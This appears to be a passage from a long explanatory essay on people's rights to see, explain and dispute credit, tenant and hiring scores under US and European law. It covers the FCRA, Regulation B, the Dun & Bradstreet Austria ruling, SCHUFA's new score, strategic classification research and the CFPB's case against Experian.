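The biggest gap is in the Act itself, which does not require an agency to disclose "any information concerning credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". A later part of section 609 restores a right to credit scores. For a reasonable fee, a person can get their current score, its date, the range of possible scores, the name of whoever supplied it, and up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if one is the number of recent enquiries), in order of importance. But the Act defines a credit score as the output of a statistical tool that lenders use to predict credit behaviour such as default. A score that predicts whether a tenant will damage a flat, or how well a candidate suits a job, does not fit that definition.

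The credit score a person buys may not be the one a lender used, since lenders use many different models. But when someone is refused because of a credit score, section 615 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the notice of refusal to include the score used and the key factors that affected it.

If the court in *Kistler v. Eightfold* decides that Match Scores are consumer reports, Eightfold could still refuse to disclose a score to an applicant who asked for her file, because the score is probably a "predictor". But an employer that meant to reject her because of the score would first have to send her a copy of the report, which would consist mostly of the score. Tenants get no such advance copy, so a landlord and a screening firm can lawfully keep a tenant score secret throughout.

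### The reasons a lender has to give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also entitled rejected borrowers to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it rejects her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just say that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

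The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one that sounds strange, such as the age of the applicant's car. Copying the key factors from a credit bureau's score is not enough, since the lender may have refused her for something else. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

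But a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. Rejected applicants therefore have to work out what was wrong with each factor listed.

Complex models make even the list hard to produce. In a 2022 circular quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB told lenders that using technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" did not excuse them from giving reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned them against ticking the nearest reason on the agency's sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules, policy statements*, 2025). But the regulation and its commentary still require the actual reasons, so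 a lender that cannot tell which factors caused a refusal cannot comply.

Regulators can also inspect lenders' letters. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that financial regulators may inspect a lender routinely, without suspecting anything, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. The lending rules do not cover companies that only sell scores. A lender that buys a score must still give the reasons, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply them.

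No federal law puts the same duty on employers or landlords. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to credit, and in *Laramore v. Ritchie Realty* (2005) the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary residential lease is not credit, because the tenant pays rent as it comes due and so does not defer a debt. Laws against job and housing discrimination forbid rejecting applicants for certain reasons, but they don't require employers or landlords to state their actual reason. The FCRA requires them to tell applicants that a report contributed to the decision, but not to give the reason for it.

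Treating hiring differently from lending has some justification. A lender can approve everyone above its pass mark, so it can always work out where a rejected applicant lost points. A hospital with one vacancy has to reject good candidates, and the real reason may be that someone else was better. But that justification hardly applies to an employer who rules out everyone with a certain kind of conviction, or to a landlord who insists on a minimum score, because either could state the rule in a sentence.

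### Two main reasons from one scorecard

Even an honest lender has to choose how to select the reasons it gives. Suppose an applicant scores 320 on a scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 350. The averages in this table are for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average | Points below maximum | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File age | 60 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
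| Missed payments | 170 | 200 | 185 | 30 | 15 |
| Credit use | 90 | 150 | 95 | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 320 | 450 | 350 | 130 | 30 |

When she is measured against the maximum, her main problem is credit use (how much of her available credit she has borrowed), followed by file age and then missed payments. Measuring her against the average reverses this order.

Both calculations are correct. Hardly anyone earns many of the points available for credit use, so her 60-point shortfall from the maximum is normal. People who passed were 55 points below it on average. Nearly all of them had a good payment record, so her 15-point shortfall there stands out. Comparing her with the maximum shows where she could gain the most points, while comparing her with people who got the loan shows how she differed from them.

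The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, as in the table, or with the average for everyone who applied. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar, which rules out using the maximum in this example. But the two approved methods can also produce different answers, and a lender could lawfully give her either one. If all applicants averaged 80, 175 and 100, she would be 20, 5 and 10 points short, and her main problem would be the age of her file.

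The FCRA's key factors add to the confusion because section 609 requires them in order of importance but doesn't specify what comparison to use when ranking them. One letter could therefore contain two lists in opposite orders. If a lender uses thirty factors rather than three, it has to leave most of them out, so its ranking method also determines which ones the applicant learns about.

### "You would have passed if"

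*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by telling people what small change would have altered the result. Our applicant needed 30 more points. Suppose the scorecard gives 90 points to someone who has borrowed 45% of her credit limit and 120 to someone who has borrowed 20%. If her limit is $10,000, the lender could tell her that she would have passed if she had owed $2,000 instead of $4,500. That is much more useful to her than being given "credit use" as the reason, and the lender can say it without publishing its formula.

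It could just as truthfully tell her that she would have passed with no missed payments, which would have earned her the full 200 points, or with a file old enough to earn 90. She can pay down a debt fairly quickly if she has the money, but missed payments take years to fade, and she can only wait for her file to age. The lender chooses which of these explanations to give and has no particular reason to choose the one most useful to her.

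*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) criticises the assumption that people can change one fact and leave the rest alone. The applicant might pay off $2,500 and then cancel a card with a $4,000 limit to avoid further debt. Her total limit falls to $6,000, the $2,000 she still owes is 33% of it, and she fails again. The lender may also have raised its pass mark by the time she returns.

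A counterfactual works less well for a job, because whether the bookkeeper would have been hired depends on who else applied. It also takes the data as given. If the hospital told her that she would have passed without the conviction, she would know which entry to dispute, and that might be the most valuable thing anyone could tell her. But someone whose conviction was real would not learn whether it should have counted.

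### The €10 phone contract

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and ask where the data came from, why the organisation uses it and who has received it. The organisation normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for the first copy. The right covers scores too, so the exclusion in section 609 has no European counterpart. If the organisation makes the kind of automated decision that Article 22 regulates, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", though for years it was unclear how much information that required.

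The case that settled the question began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the courts call CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data-protection authority, which ordered the company to explain how it had rated her. The company challenged the order in court and claimed trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

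CK had won, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so because it considered Dun & Bradstreet's explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing since losing. CK sued again, in the Vienna Administrative Court. The court noticed that, according to the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

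An expert appointed by the court thought that CK needed to see her own data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the bands within which the company treated different people alike. The expert also wanted details of at least 25 comparable people whom the company had scored by the same rule, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the opinion of the court adviser known as the Advocate General (Richard de la Tour, 2024). CK could then have checked whether the company had really used that formula. But the 25 had not agreed to let her see their finances, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what to do.

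On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people a "right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest an automated decision without knowing the reasons for it.

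Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow either. A company cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and her colleagues had proposed. CK could also demand the profile that the phone company had actually received, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why it contradicted the one it had shown her.

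The expert wanted CK to be able to check what the company told her, while the Court mainly wanted her to be able to understand it. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" explanation was easy to understand, but it doesn't seem to have described the profile that lost her the contract. A person who receives a short, clear explanation can't easily tell whether it is true, so somebody else has to see the evidence.

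Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that no country may decide the matter in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part.

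The Court left it to those authorities and courts to weigh the harm disclosure would do to the business against the person's need for the particular detail to contest the decision. They will presumably differ on this, at least at first. The Vienna court had also objected to the whole procedure because the person still cannot test material that only the judge has seen. That is a real loss, though a smaller one than under the older approach, reflected in a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that SCHUFA could keep its weightings secret. Blasek (2025) sums up the new position as a duty to disclose as much as people need to exercise their rights effectively.

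### German courts and SCHUFA's new score

Applicants are entitled to an explanation only if there was an automated decision, and German courts have required claimants to show that there was one. After the Court of Justice sent the SCHUFA case back to Wiesbaden, the administrative court there concluded that the claimant could demand meaningful information from SCHUFA, according to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland. The appeals court in Munich was stricter with a man who wanted to stop SCHUFA's automated scoring altogether. It saw no basis for an injunction unless he could point to a decision based mainly on his score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

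In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside four Dresden judgments on how much SCHUFA has to explain, and the Dresden court must now hear the cases again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). People can demand details of the calculation if the score was decisive in a company's decision. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, called this a win for the data collectors, while Bergmann (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, thought it strengthened the right of access. Both have a point, because the right is now stronger for anyone who can show how the phone company or bank used the score, but rejected customers seldom know this and the company has little reason to tell them.

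SCHUFA had meanwhile published how it calculates its new score, launched in March 2026. The score uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points and runs from 100 to 999. People can look up their points for each criterion and add them up, and SCHUFA describes the result as the world's first completely transparent credit score. According to PwC Legal, someone who has never defaulted gets 264 points for that, while someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is unsettled. People can therefore work out for themselves how a different payment history would change their score. A newly settled default lowers the score by 164 points compared with never having defaulted, and 52 of those points return after two years.

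But the score customers see may not be the one a company used to decide on their application. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the companies that used its old industry scores had switched to the new one. SCHUFA expected half to have switched by the end of 2026, and the rest have until the end of 2028. Until then, a company may still turn a customer down based on one of the six older scores rather than the new score, whose twelve criteria are published.

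Complaints continue. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. One person with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts scored 695. Others who asked why they had lost points for moving house or changing banks got a general description of the method. SCHUFA offered to correct how long one consumer had lived at an address, but only if the consumer paid for and submitted an official certificate. The federation picked striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are. But they suggest that people want to know both how many points they lose for moving house and what moving has to do with paying bills, and the card doesn't explain that connection.

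A new German law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, applies from November 2026 and adds more detailed requirements on transparency and the data firms may use. How many people look up their score may also matter. A survey reported by Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, found that most Germans had never done so.

### How firms answer requests, and when they might refuse

The usefulness of a right of access depends on the replies people get, and researchers who have sent requests have mostly been disappointed. In *Collectively Exercising the Right of Access* (2018), Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten worked with Dutch participants who sent more than a hundred requests to organisations that held their data. Breaches of the rules were widespread, and the participants did not feel that they had learned much about what happened to their data. Comparing replies helped them see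 when an organisation had left out details that another had provided.

Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, sent requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the companies could not be reached or never replied, and 15% to 53% answered properly. The share of proper answers fell between the arrival of the GDPR in 2018 and the last round. Some replies were misleading. The study did not cover screening firms, and a credit bureau that handles thousands of requests probably has a better routine for them. But the researchers asked mostly for copies of data, which are far easier to provide than an explanation of a score.

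Someone who gets a poor answer can complain to the authority, but this can take years, and by then the job or flat will be gone. In the Austrian case published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), a man first emailed his request in April 2021 and complained in July. The authority partly upheld his complaint in January 2022, but the country's highest administrative court was still dealing with the case in June 2026.

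Organisations can already refuse requests that are plainly unfounded or excessive. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also let them refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Under current German case law, the person's motive does not matter. In a case described by the law firm Loschelder (2026), the Federal Court of Justice held that a man was entitled to his data even though he wanted them to prepare a claim for repayment.

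Businesses have a fair complaint about people who file requests mainly to be a nuisance or to extract a settlement. But a rejected applicant often wants her file for a purpose that the new wording puts in doubt, such as finding out whether the employer discriminated against her or suing for lost wages. A firm with something to hide would argue that these purposes do not count as protecting her data.

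### California's right of access

From 1 January 2027, people in California can ask businesses covered by the state's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) how the technology affected a significant decision about them. The business must explain in plain language what it used the technology for, the logic that produced the output for that person, and how it used the output to make its decision. It normally has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90. Colorado's new law instead requires an explanation after a refusal.

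This would help the bookkeeper much more than section 609 does. If the ranking software had replaced human judgement and the hospital counted as a business under the statute, she could learn her ranking and how the hospital used it, without first having to show that anyone had sold a consumer report.

California protects applicants less than Europe does when a business claims a trade secret. A Californian business may leave trade secrets out of its answer, along with information that would help people commit fraud, and it makes the initial decision about what qualifies. In Europe, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that wants to withhold a trade secret has to show it to somebody independent. An applicant in California who gets a thin reply can complain to the state's privacy agency or its attorney general, but she will find it hard to tell whether the business withheld information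 because it was a trade secret or because disclosing it was inconvenient.

### Whether disclosure invites gaming

Besides citing competition, firms defend secrecy by arguing that if applicants know how a score works, they will manipulate it and it will stop predicting anything. The objection is serious, and computer scientists have studied it as "strategic classification", a name taken from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters.

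In a simple version, a lender publishes a pass mark *t*. An applicant's true score is *x*, each fake point costs her *c*, and the loan is worth *b* to her. She will pay for at most *b*/*c* fake points, so everyone passes whose true score is at least

*t* − *b*/*c*.

If the pass mark is 350, the loan is worth $600 and a fake point costs $20, applicants can afford up to 30 fake points. Everyone with a true score of 320 or more therefore gets a loan, including the applicant in the table, who just breaks even.

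The lender can anticipate this and raise the published mark to 380. Reaching that mark is now worthwhile only for people with a true score of 350 or more, so the lender chooses the same borrowers as it would if nobody cheated. But the borrowers now bear the cost. Someone with a true score of 365 deserves the loan but has to spend $300 on fake points to get it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt showed that this burden can fall hardest on groups who find it expensive to change their data. If a fake point costs another applicant $60, he can afford only ten, so he is refused if his true score is below 370.

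So far the model treats every change as a fake. But our applicant could also gain her 30 points by paying off $2,500 of debt, which would reduce her repayments and probably make her a safer borrower. Or a relative could add her to a credit card opened fifteen years ago. If the scorecard counts such accounts, this might earn her 30 points for file age, but she would be exactly as risky as before. If she only wants the loan, she will choose the cheaper option. The lender can encourage her to pay off the debt by giving less weight to accounts that belong to someone else. It doesn't have to hide anything to do this, though it loses a little information about people who share a card for ordinary family reasons.

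Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, found that if any reasonable rule can steer people towards real improvement in this way, a simple weighted sum can too. That is encouraging for published scorecards, which are weighted sums. But it is hard to tell which changes are real improvements. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) showed that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires working out what causes what, and a lender's data usually contain only correlations.

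SCHUFA's points for stability illustrate the problem. People who rarely move or change banks may well pay their bills more reliably on average. But some of the consumers in the vzbv report felt forced to think about their score before switching to a cheaper provider. Someone who keeps an expensive account for that reason really has stayed with her bank, but doing so leaves her with less money and doesn't make her a better borrower.

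The best case for secrecy assumes that applicants know nothing about the rule. The lender could then keep its mark at 350 and choose the right people, and nobody would waste money on fake points. In reality, people compare notes, read advice online and pay consultants, so they get a rough idea of the rule, and some get a much better idea than others.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares a hidden rule with a published one when applicants guess in this way. It calls the extra mistakes that a firm makes by hiding its rule the price of opacity. The lender in the example could make such a mistake if it expected gaming and secretly set its cutoff at 380, while an applicant with a true score of 365 believed the cutoff was 350. She would see no need to do anything, and the lender would reject a borrower it wanted. The paper gives conditions under which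 a firm is certain to do better by publishing its rule. It does not show that publishing is always better, and a firm whose applicants really don't know the rule may still gain from hiding it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this kind of gaming in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Through an app, they paid participants if an algorithm used their phone activity to place them in a particular category, such as high earners, and they showed some participants how the algorithm worked. People changed their behaviour to suit it. When the rule was public, an algorithm designed to account for how easily people could change each habit did better than a standard one. The worry about gaming is therefore justified for a model that ignores it, but a firm can reduce the problem without keeping its model secret.

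There is also good evidence on how people respond to seeing their credit score. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran an experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers, published in 2021 as *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* All could look up their score on the lender's website, but only some got regular emails telling them it was there. The borrowers who got the emails made fewer late payments, and their scores rose by less than a point on average. In a survey, they were less likely to overestimate their score, which may be why they took more care.

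An effect that small will not get many people a loan, but the reminder was cheap, and paying on time is a real improvement whatever the borrower's motive. The experiment showed people their score and general information about it, but not the full formula, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if lenders published everything. There seems to be no comparable experiment with tenant or hiring scores, which applicants can rarely see.

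## Disputing the data and contesting the decision

If a bookkeeper applies for a job at a hospital and her background check includes a stranger's conviction, she can ask the screening firm to remove it. Even if the firm does, she still has to persuade the hospital to hire her, because the hospital decides how much weight to give each fact in her file.

Suppose the hospital's software scores applicants out of 100 and the hospital rejects anyone below 70. The bookkeeper scores 45, having lost 20 points for the conviction and the rest for an unpaid medical bill and a two-year gap between jobs. After she disputes the conviction, the screening firm deletes it and her score rises to 65, but the hospital still rejects her. She has nothing left to correct, since the bill is hers and the gap is real. She may think a medical bill is a poor guide to how well someone keeps books, but the FCRA does not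 require the hospital to consider that argument.

### A dispute under the FCRA

Section 611 of the Act, titled *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* in the U.S. Code, covers factual corrections. The bookkeeper sends her dispute to the screening firm, which must investigate it for free. The firm may dismiss a dispute as frivolous, for example if she gives too little detail, but it must tell her so within five business days. Otherwise, it has five business days to send the dispute and all the relevant information she provided to whoever supplied the entry. For a credit card debt, that would be the bank. For a conviction, it may be a data vendor whose records contain the same mistaken match, so a serious investigation requires comparing her details with those in the court file.

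The firm has 30 days to finish investigating a dispute. It can take up to 15 more if the applicant sends further relevant information during that time, so a document that helps her case can also delay it. People who check early and find an error in the free annual copy of their file may have to wait 45 days even if they send nothing further.

The firm must then correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or incomplete. It must also delete or change anything it cannot verify, which in principle favours the applicant. The firm sends her the result in writing within five business days. If she asks, it must give notice of the deletion to any employer that received the report in the past two years. The hospital would then know that the conviction was not hers, but the Act does not require it to reconsider her.

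If the firm decides that the conviction is hers, she can add a statement of dispute to her file. The firm may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports must mention the dispute and include her statement or a summary. A recruiter might read it and call her, but software that takes in only dates, amounts and offence codes won't process it.

The Act lets the firm restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that the entry is complete and accurate. The firm must tell the applicant within five business days of restoring it.

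### How an investigation becomes a comparison of databases

Disputes about credit data mostly pass through a web platform called e-OSCAR. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), from its lawsuit against the credit bureau Experian, describes the exchange. The bureau fills in a one-page form with the consumer's identifying details, the account as it currently appears, and a three-digit code for the type of dispute. It sometimes adds a short description or attaches documents. The bank looks up the account and returns a two-digit code for keeping, changing or deleting the entry. The two companies typically have no other contact about the dispute.

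This works well if the bureau holds an old or garbled copy of the bank's data, because the bank has the correct version. But if the bank's own database is wrong, the bank just confirms the mistake.

Suppose a man settled a $5,000 bank debt for $3,000, but the bank never recorded the settlement, so its database still shows $2,000 owing. He disputes the debt on Experian's website. According to the CFPB, the site's menu has no option for a settled account, and Experian tells people in his position to choose "Account paid in full". Experian translates this into a code that means only that he disputes the account's status or history. A clerk at the bank looks up the account, finds $2,000 outstanding and confirms the debt. His settlement letter would have resolved the matter, but the CFPB alleges that Experian's staff do not always attach such documents.

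Bureaus have good reasons to automate. Experian typically handles over a million disputes a month, and a bank usually knows better than a bureau whether its customer has paid. But staffing leaves little time for hard cases. According to ProPublica (2026), TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. That is about 222,000 items per person, or one every 32 seconds over 250 eight-hour days. Software presumably handled many of them, and TransUnion says it has since added staff, though it would not say how many.

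Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica she had spent nearly a year trying to get her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan removed from her credit reports. The loan had lowered her credit score by roughly 85 points. All three major credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December she wrote again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming she was not responsible for it. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute came from her.

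### The CFPB's case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025 over what the agency called "sham investigations". It alleges that Experian uses misleading codes and accepts answers from banks that cannot be right. For example, some banks reported that a borrower first fell behind on a loan a month after paying it off, and others reported an overdue amount larger than the whole debt. The agency says Experian sometimes changed such answers by preset rules to make them look consistent, without asking the bank what had happened.

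The CFPB also alleges that some of the letters Experian sent at the end of a dispute gave the outcome as "Updated" above identical before-and-after pictures of the account. It says Experian stops a deleted debt from returning only if the same company reports it again, so the debt can reappear if a bank deletes it after a dispute and sells it to a debt buyer, which reports it under its own name. The complaint also says Experian missed the five-day deadline for forwarding more than 2 million disputes between January 2018 and October 2021.

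Experian denies the allegations. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said it investigates every dispute thoroughly and goes "above and beyond the requirements of the law". In court it argued that the CFPB had sued too late and had not shown that any report was wrong. It also pointed out that appeals courts had accepted the coded exchange, that the CFPB itself had praised its automated methods, and that no court had required a bureau to detect a deleted debt reported by a new owner.

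Judge Michelle Williams Court of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected most of Experian's arguments in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025). She held that a private plaintiff has to show an inaccuracy but a regulator enforcing the Act does not. In the cases Experian cited, the credit bureau had no reason to doubt the supplier, whereas the CFPB says Experian often had evidence in its own files that the supplier was wrong. She also noted that the Act's rule on reinsertion is not limited to the original supplier. But she dismissed three claims because they were filed too late and two others because the CFPB had described only possible harm, and allowed the agency to amend them.

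The case has continued under new leadership at the CFPB. In March 2025 the judge refused the agency's request to pause it, according to Law360. The agency dropped six other FCRA cases but continued this one, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*., the agency filed a new complaint in August 2025, the judge allowed it to proceed in October, and she struck out some of Experian's defences in January 2026. The two sides were then still gathering evidence, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

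Experian's best argument is probably about cost, since a bureau that telephoned the bank about each of a million monthly disputes would need a far larger staff. But the CFPB mostly asks for less than that, such as sending the bank the right dispute code and the consumer's letter, and checking again when the bank's answer contradicts itself or a public bankruptcy record.

### What the complaint numbers show

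People who can't resolve a problem with a company can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and publishes data on the response. It received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and nearly 19 times as many as in 2019, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million concerned credit or consumer reporting, and 5.1 million of those were about Equifax, Experian or TransUnion. Complaints about other kinds of report, such as background checks, were less common but also more than doubled from their average over the previous two years.

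These figures are a bad measure of how many reports contain errors. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single session, and credit repair firms charge people to challenge even accurate entries. The CFPB adds that AI agents are making the problem worse.

It is also unclear how many of these people had disputed the data before they complained. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers said they had. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed earlier disputes slightly more often than consumers reported them. Either some of the records are poor or the companies count disputes very differently.

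ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, while TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Both companies blame illegitimate complaints, and TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel. Complaints about Equifax also surged, but its rate showed no similar fall. Equifax had settled with the CFPB in January 2025, paying $15 million and accepting oversight of how it handles disputes. Three companies are a small sample, but illegitimate complaints alone do not explain why the rate fell so much at only two of them.

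The CFPB changed its complaint system in June 2026, adding a standard process for the bureaus to follow and stronger identity protections, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. In August it announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of what went wrong, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Without those accounts, outsiders will find it harder to distinguish real grievances from complaints copied from a template.

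### A correction that comes after the job has gone

Even a careful investigation may finish too late. Suppose the hospital follows the usual advice and waits five business days after sending the bookkeeper her report. She disputes the conviction the next day. With dates from March 2026, her case could go like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | The hospital sends her the report and the pre-adverse action notice |
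| Tuesday 3 March | The screening firm receives her dispute |
| Monday 9 March | The five business days end |
| Tuesday 10 March | The hospital rejects her and offers the job to the runner-up; the screening firm reaches its deadline for forwarding her dispute |
| Monday 16 March | The runner-up accepts |
| Wednesday 1 April | The 30-day investigation period ends |
| Wednesday 8 April | The screening firm reaches its deadline for sending her the result |

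Nobody in this example has missed a deadline in section 611, and the hospital has waited as long as employers customarily do. The screening firm can wait until the day of the refusal to pass on her dispute. If she sends another document in March, the firm can have until 16 April to finish its investigation. A tenant is even worse off because tenants get no advance copy of the report.

Employers or screening firms could prevent this in several ways, at very different cost. The hospital could keep the job open until 1 April. The screening firm could check disputed entries within the five days. Or it could check every criminal record against the court file before reporting it. Suppose it sends out 1,000 reports, of which 100 list a criminal record and ten of those list somebody else's. Eight of these ten applicants dispute the record, as do seven people whose records are really theirs. An unfilled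 job costs the employer $200 per working day and a look at the court file costs $40. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Remedy | Who pays at first | Total cost | Wrongly matched people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the job for 16 more working days | Employer | $48,000 | 8 |
| Check disputed records within five days | Screening firm | $600 | 8 |
| Check every record before reporting it | Screening firm | $4,000 | 10 |

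Holding the job is by far the most expensive option, partly because the employer must wait for all 15 people who dispute a record. The runner-up must wait too. A quick check after a dispute is very cheap, but it doesn't help the two people who never object. Checking everything in advance costs $3,400 more and helps both of them. That is $1,700 each, well below the $10,000 in lost pay assumed earlier for a wrongful rejection. Checking in advance would add $4 to the price of a $25 report, a noticeable increase that the screening firm would probably pass on to employers.

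Some court files lack a full date of birth, and some court clerks take weeks to answer. Still, section 611 gives screening firms a reason to act fast. A firm that deletes a disputed entry within three business days can skip some of the paperwork if it promptly phones the consumer and confirms the deletion in writing.

California's Fair Chance Act offers a limited form of holding the job. An applicant who disputes a conviction and is gathering evidence gets at least five more business days to respond. In the example, the bookkeeper would have until 16 March, which is long enough for a quick check but more than two weeks before the federal deadline.

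### Correction and human intervention in Europe

Article 16 of the GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complicated, so the GDPR's deadlines are no shorter than the FCRA's.

The GDPR does treat the waiting period differently. Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of data can demand that the organisation restrict their use while it checks them. The organisation may keep the data but generally may not use them without the person's consent, except for a few purposes such as legal claims. Suppose the bookkeeper applies to a German hospital and disputes a debt in her file. (Article 10 makes it much less likely that a privately compiled file would include a conviction.) The hospital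 could still hire someone it preferred on other grounds, but it should not reject her over the debt until somebody has checked it. This shifts much of the burden of delay from the applicant to the organisations that want to use the data. An organisation that corrects data must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

If an organisation relies on contract or consent to make a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to put their side of the case and to contest the decision. The European data-protection authorities have advised that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result and must consider all the relevant data, including whatever the person adds. In Germany, the bookkeeper could therefore argue that her medical bill has little to do with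 bookkeeping, an argument the hospital can refuse to hear in America. But she would be making it to the organisation that rejected her, which may listen and still say no.

Article 22(3) does not entitle an applicant to a second reviewer if a recruiter properly considered her score before rejecting her, so organisations have an incentive to claim that a person reviewed the score. Uber made a similar claim after deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, but in 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that the human involvement it described was little more than symbolic.

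The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids this argument for loans. If a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation, put forward their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects someone must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law and had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A borrower whose country is late may have trouble relying on the directive directly against a private lender.

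The directive generally covers consumer credit of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. It does not cover applicants for jobs or rented homes, who still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR. American borrowers have no federal right to have a person review the decision.

### Colorado's duties

Colorado's SB 26-189 comes closer than any US federal law to letting people dispute the data and contest the decision together. From 1 January 2027, an organisation must notify people before it uses technology that materially influences a consequential decision about them. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to explain it. The person can then have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision.

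For the bookkeeper with a score of 45, the review matters at least as much as the correction. Under the FCRA, the screening firm would delete the conviction, but the hospital could ignore the correction. In Colorado, she could ask the hospital to reconsider her using the corrected file, and a reviewer might decide that falling five points short and having a medical bill don't justify rejecting a good bookkeeper.

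Colorado's law does not solve the timing problem, however. If the hospital rejects her on 10 March, it has 30 days, until 9 April, to explain its decision. By then, the runner-up in the example will have had the job for more than three weeks, so a reviewer who agreed with her might have no vacancy to offer. The duties will work better for lenders, who can still approve a loan in April, and for large employers that hire for the same job all year.

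Much also depends on the attorney general's rules, which were still in draft in September 2026 according to Epstein Becker Green, and on whether xAI challenges the new law as it did the old one.

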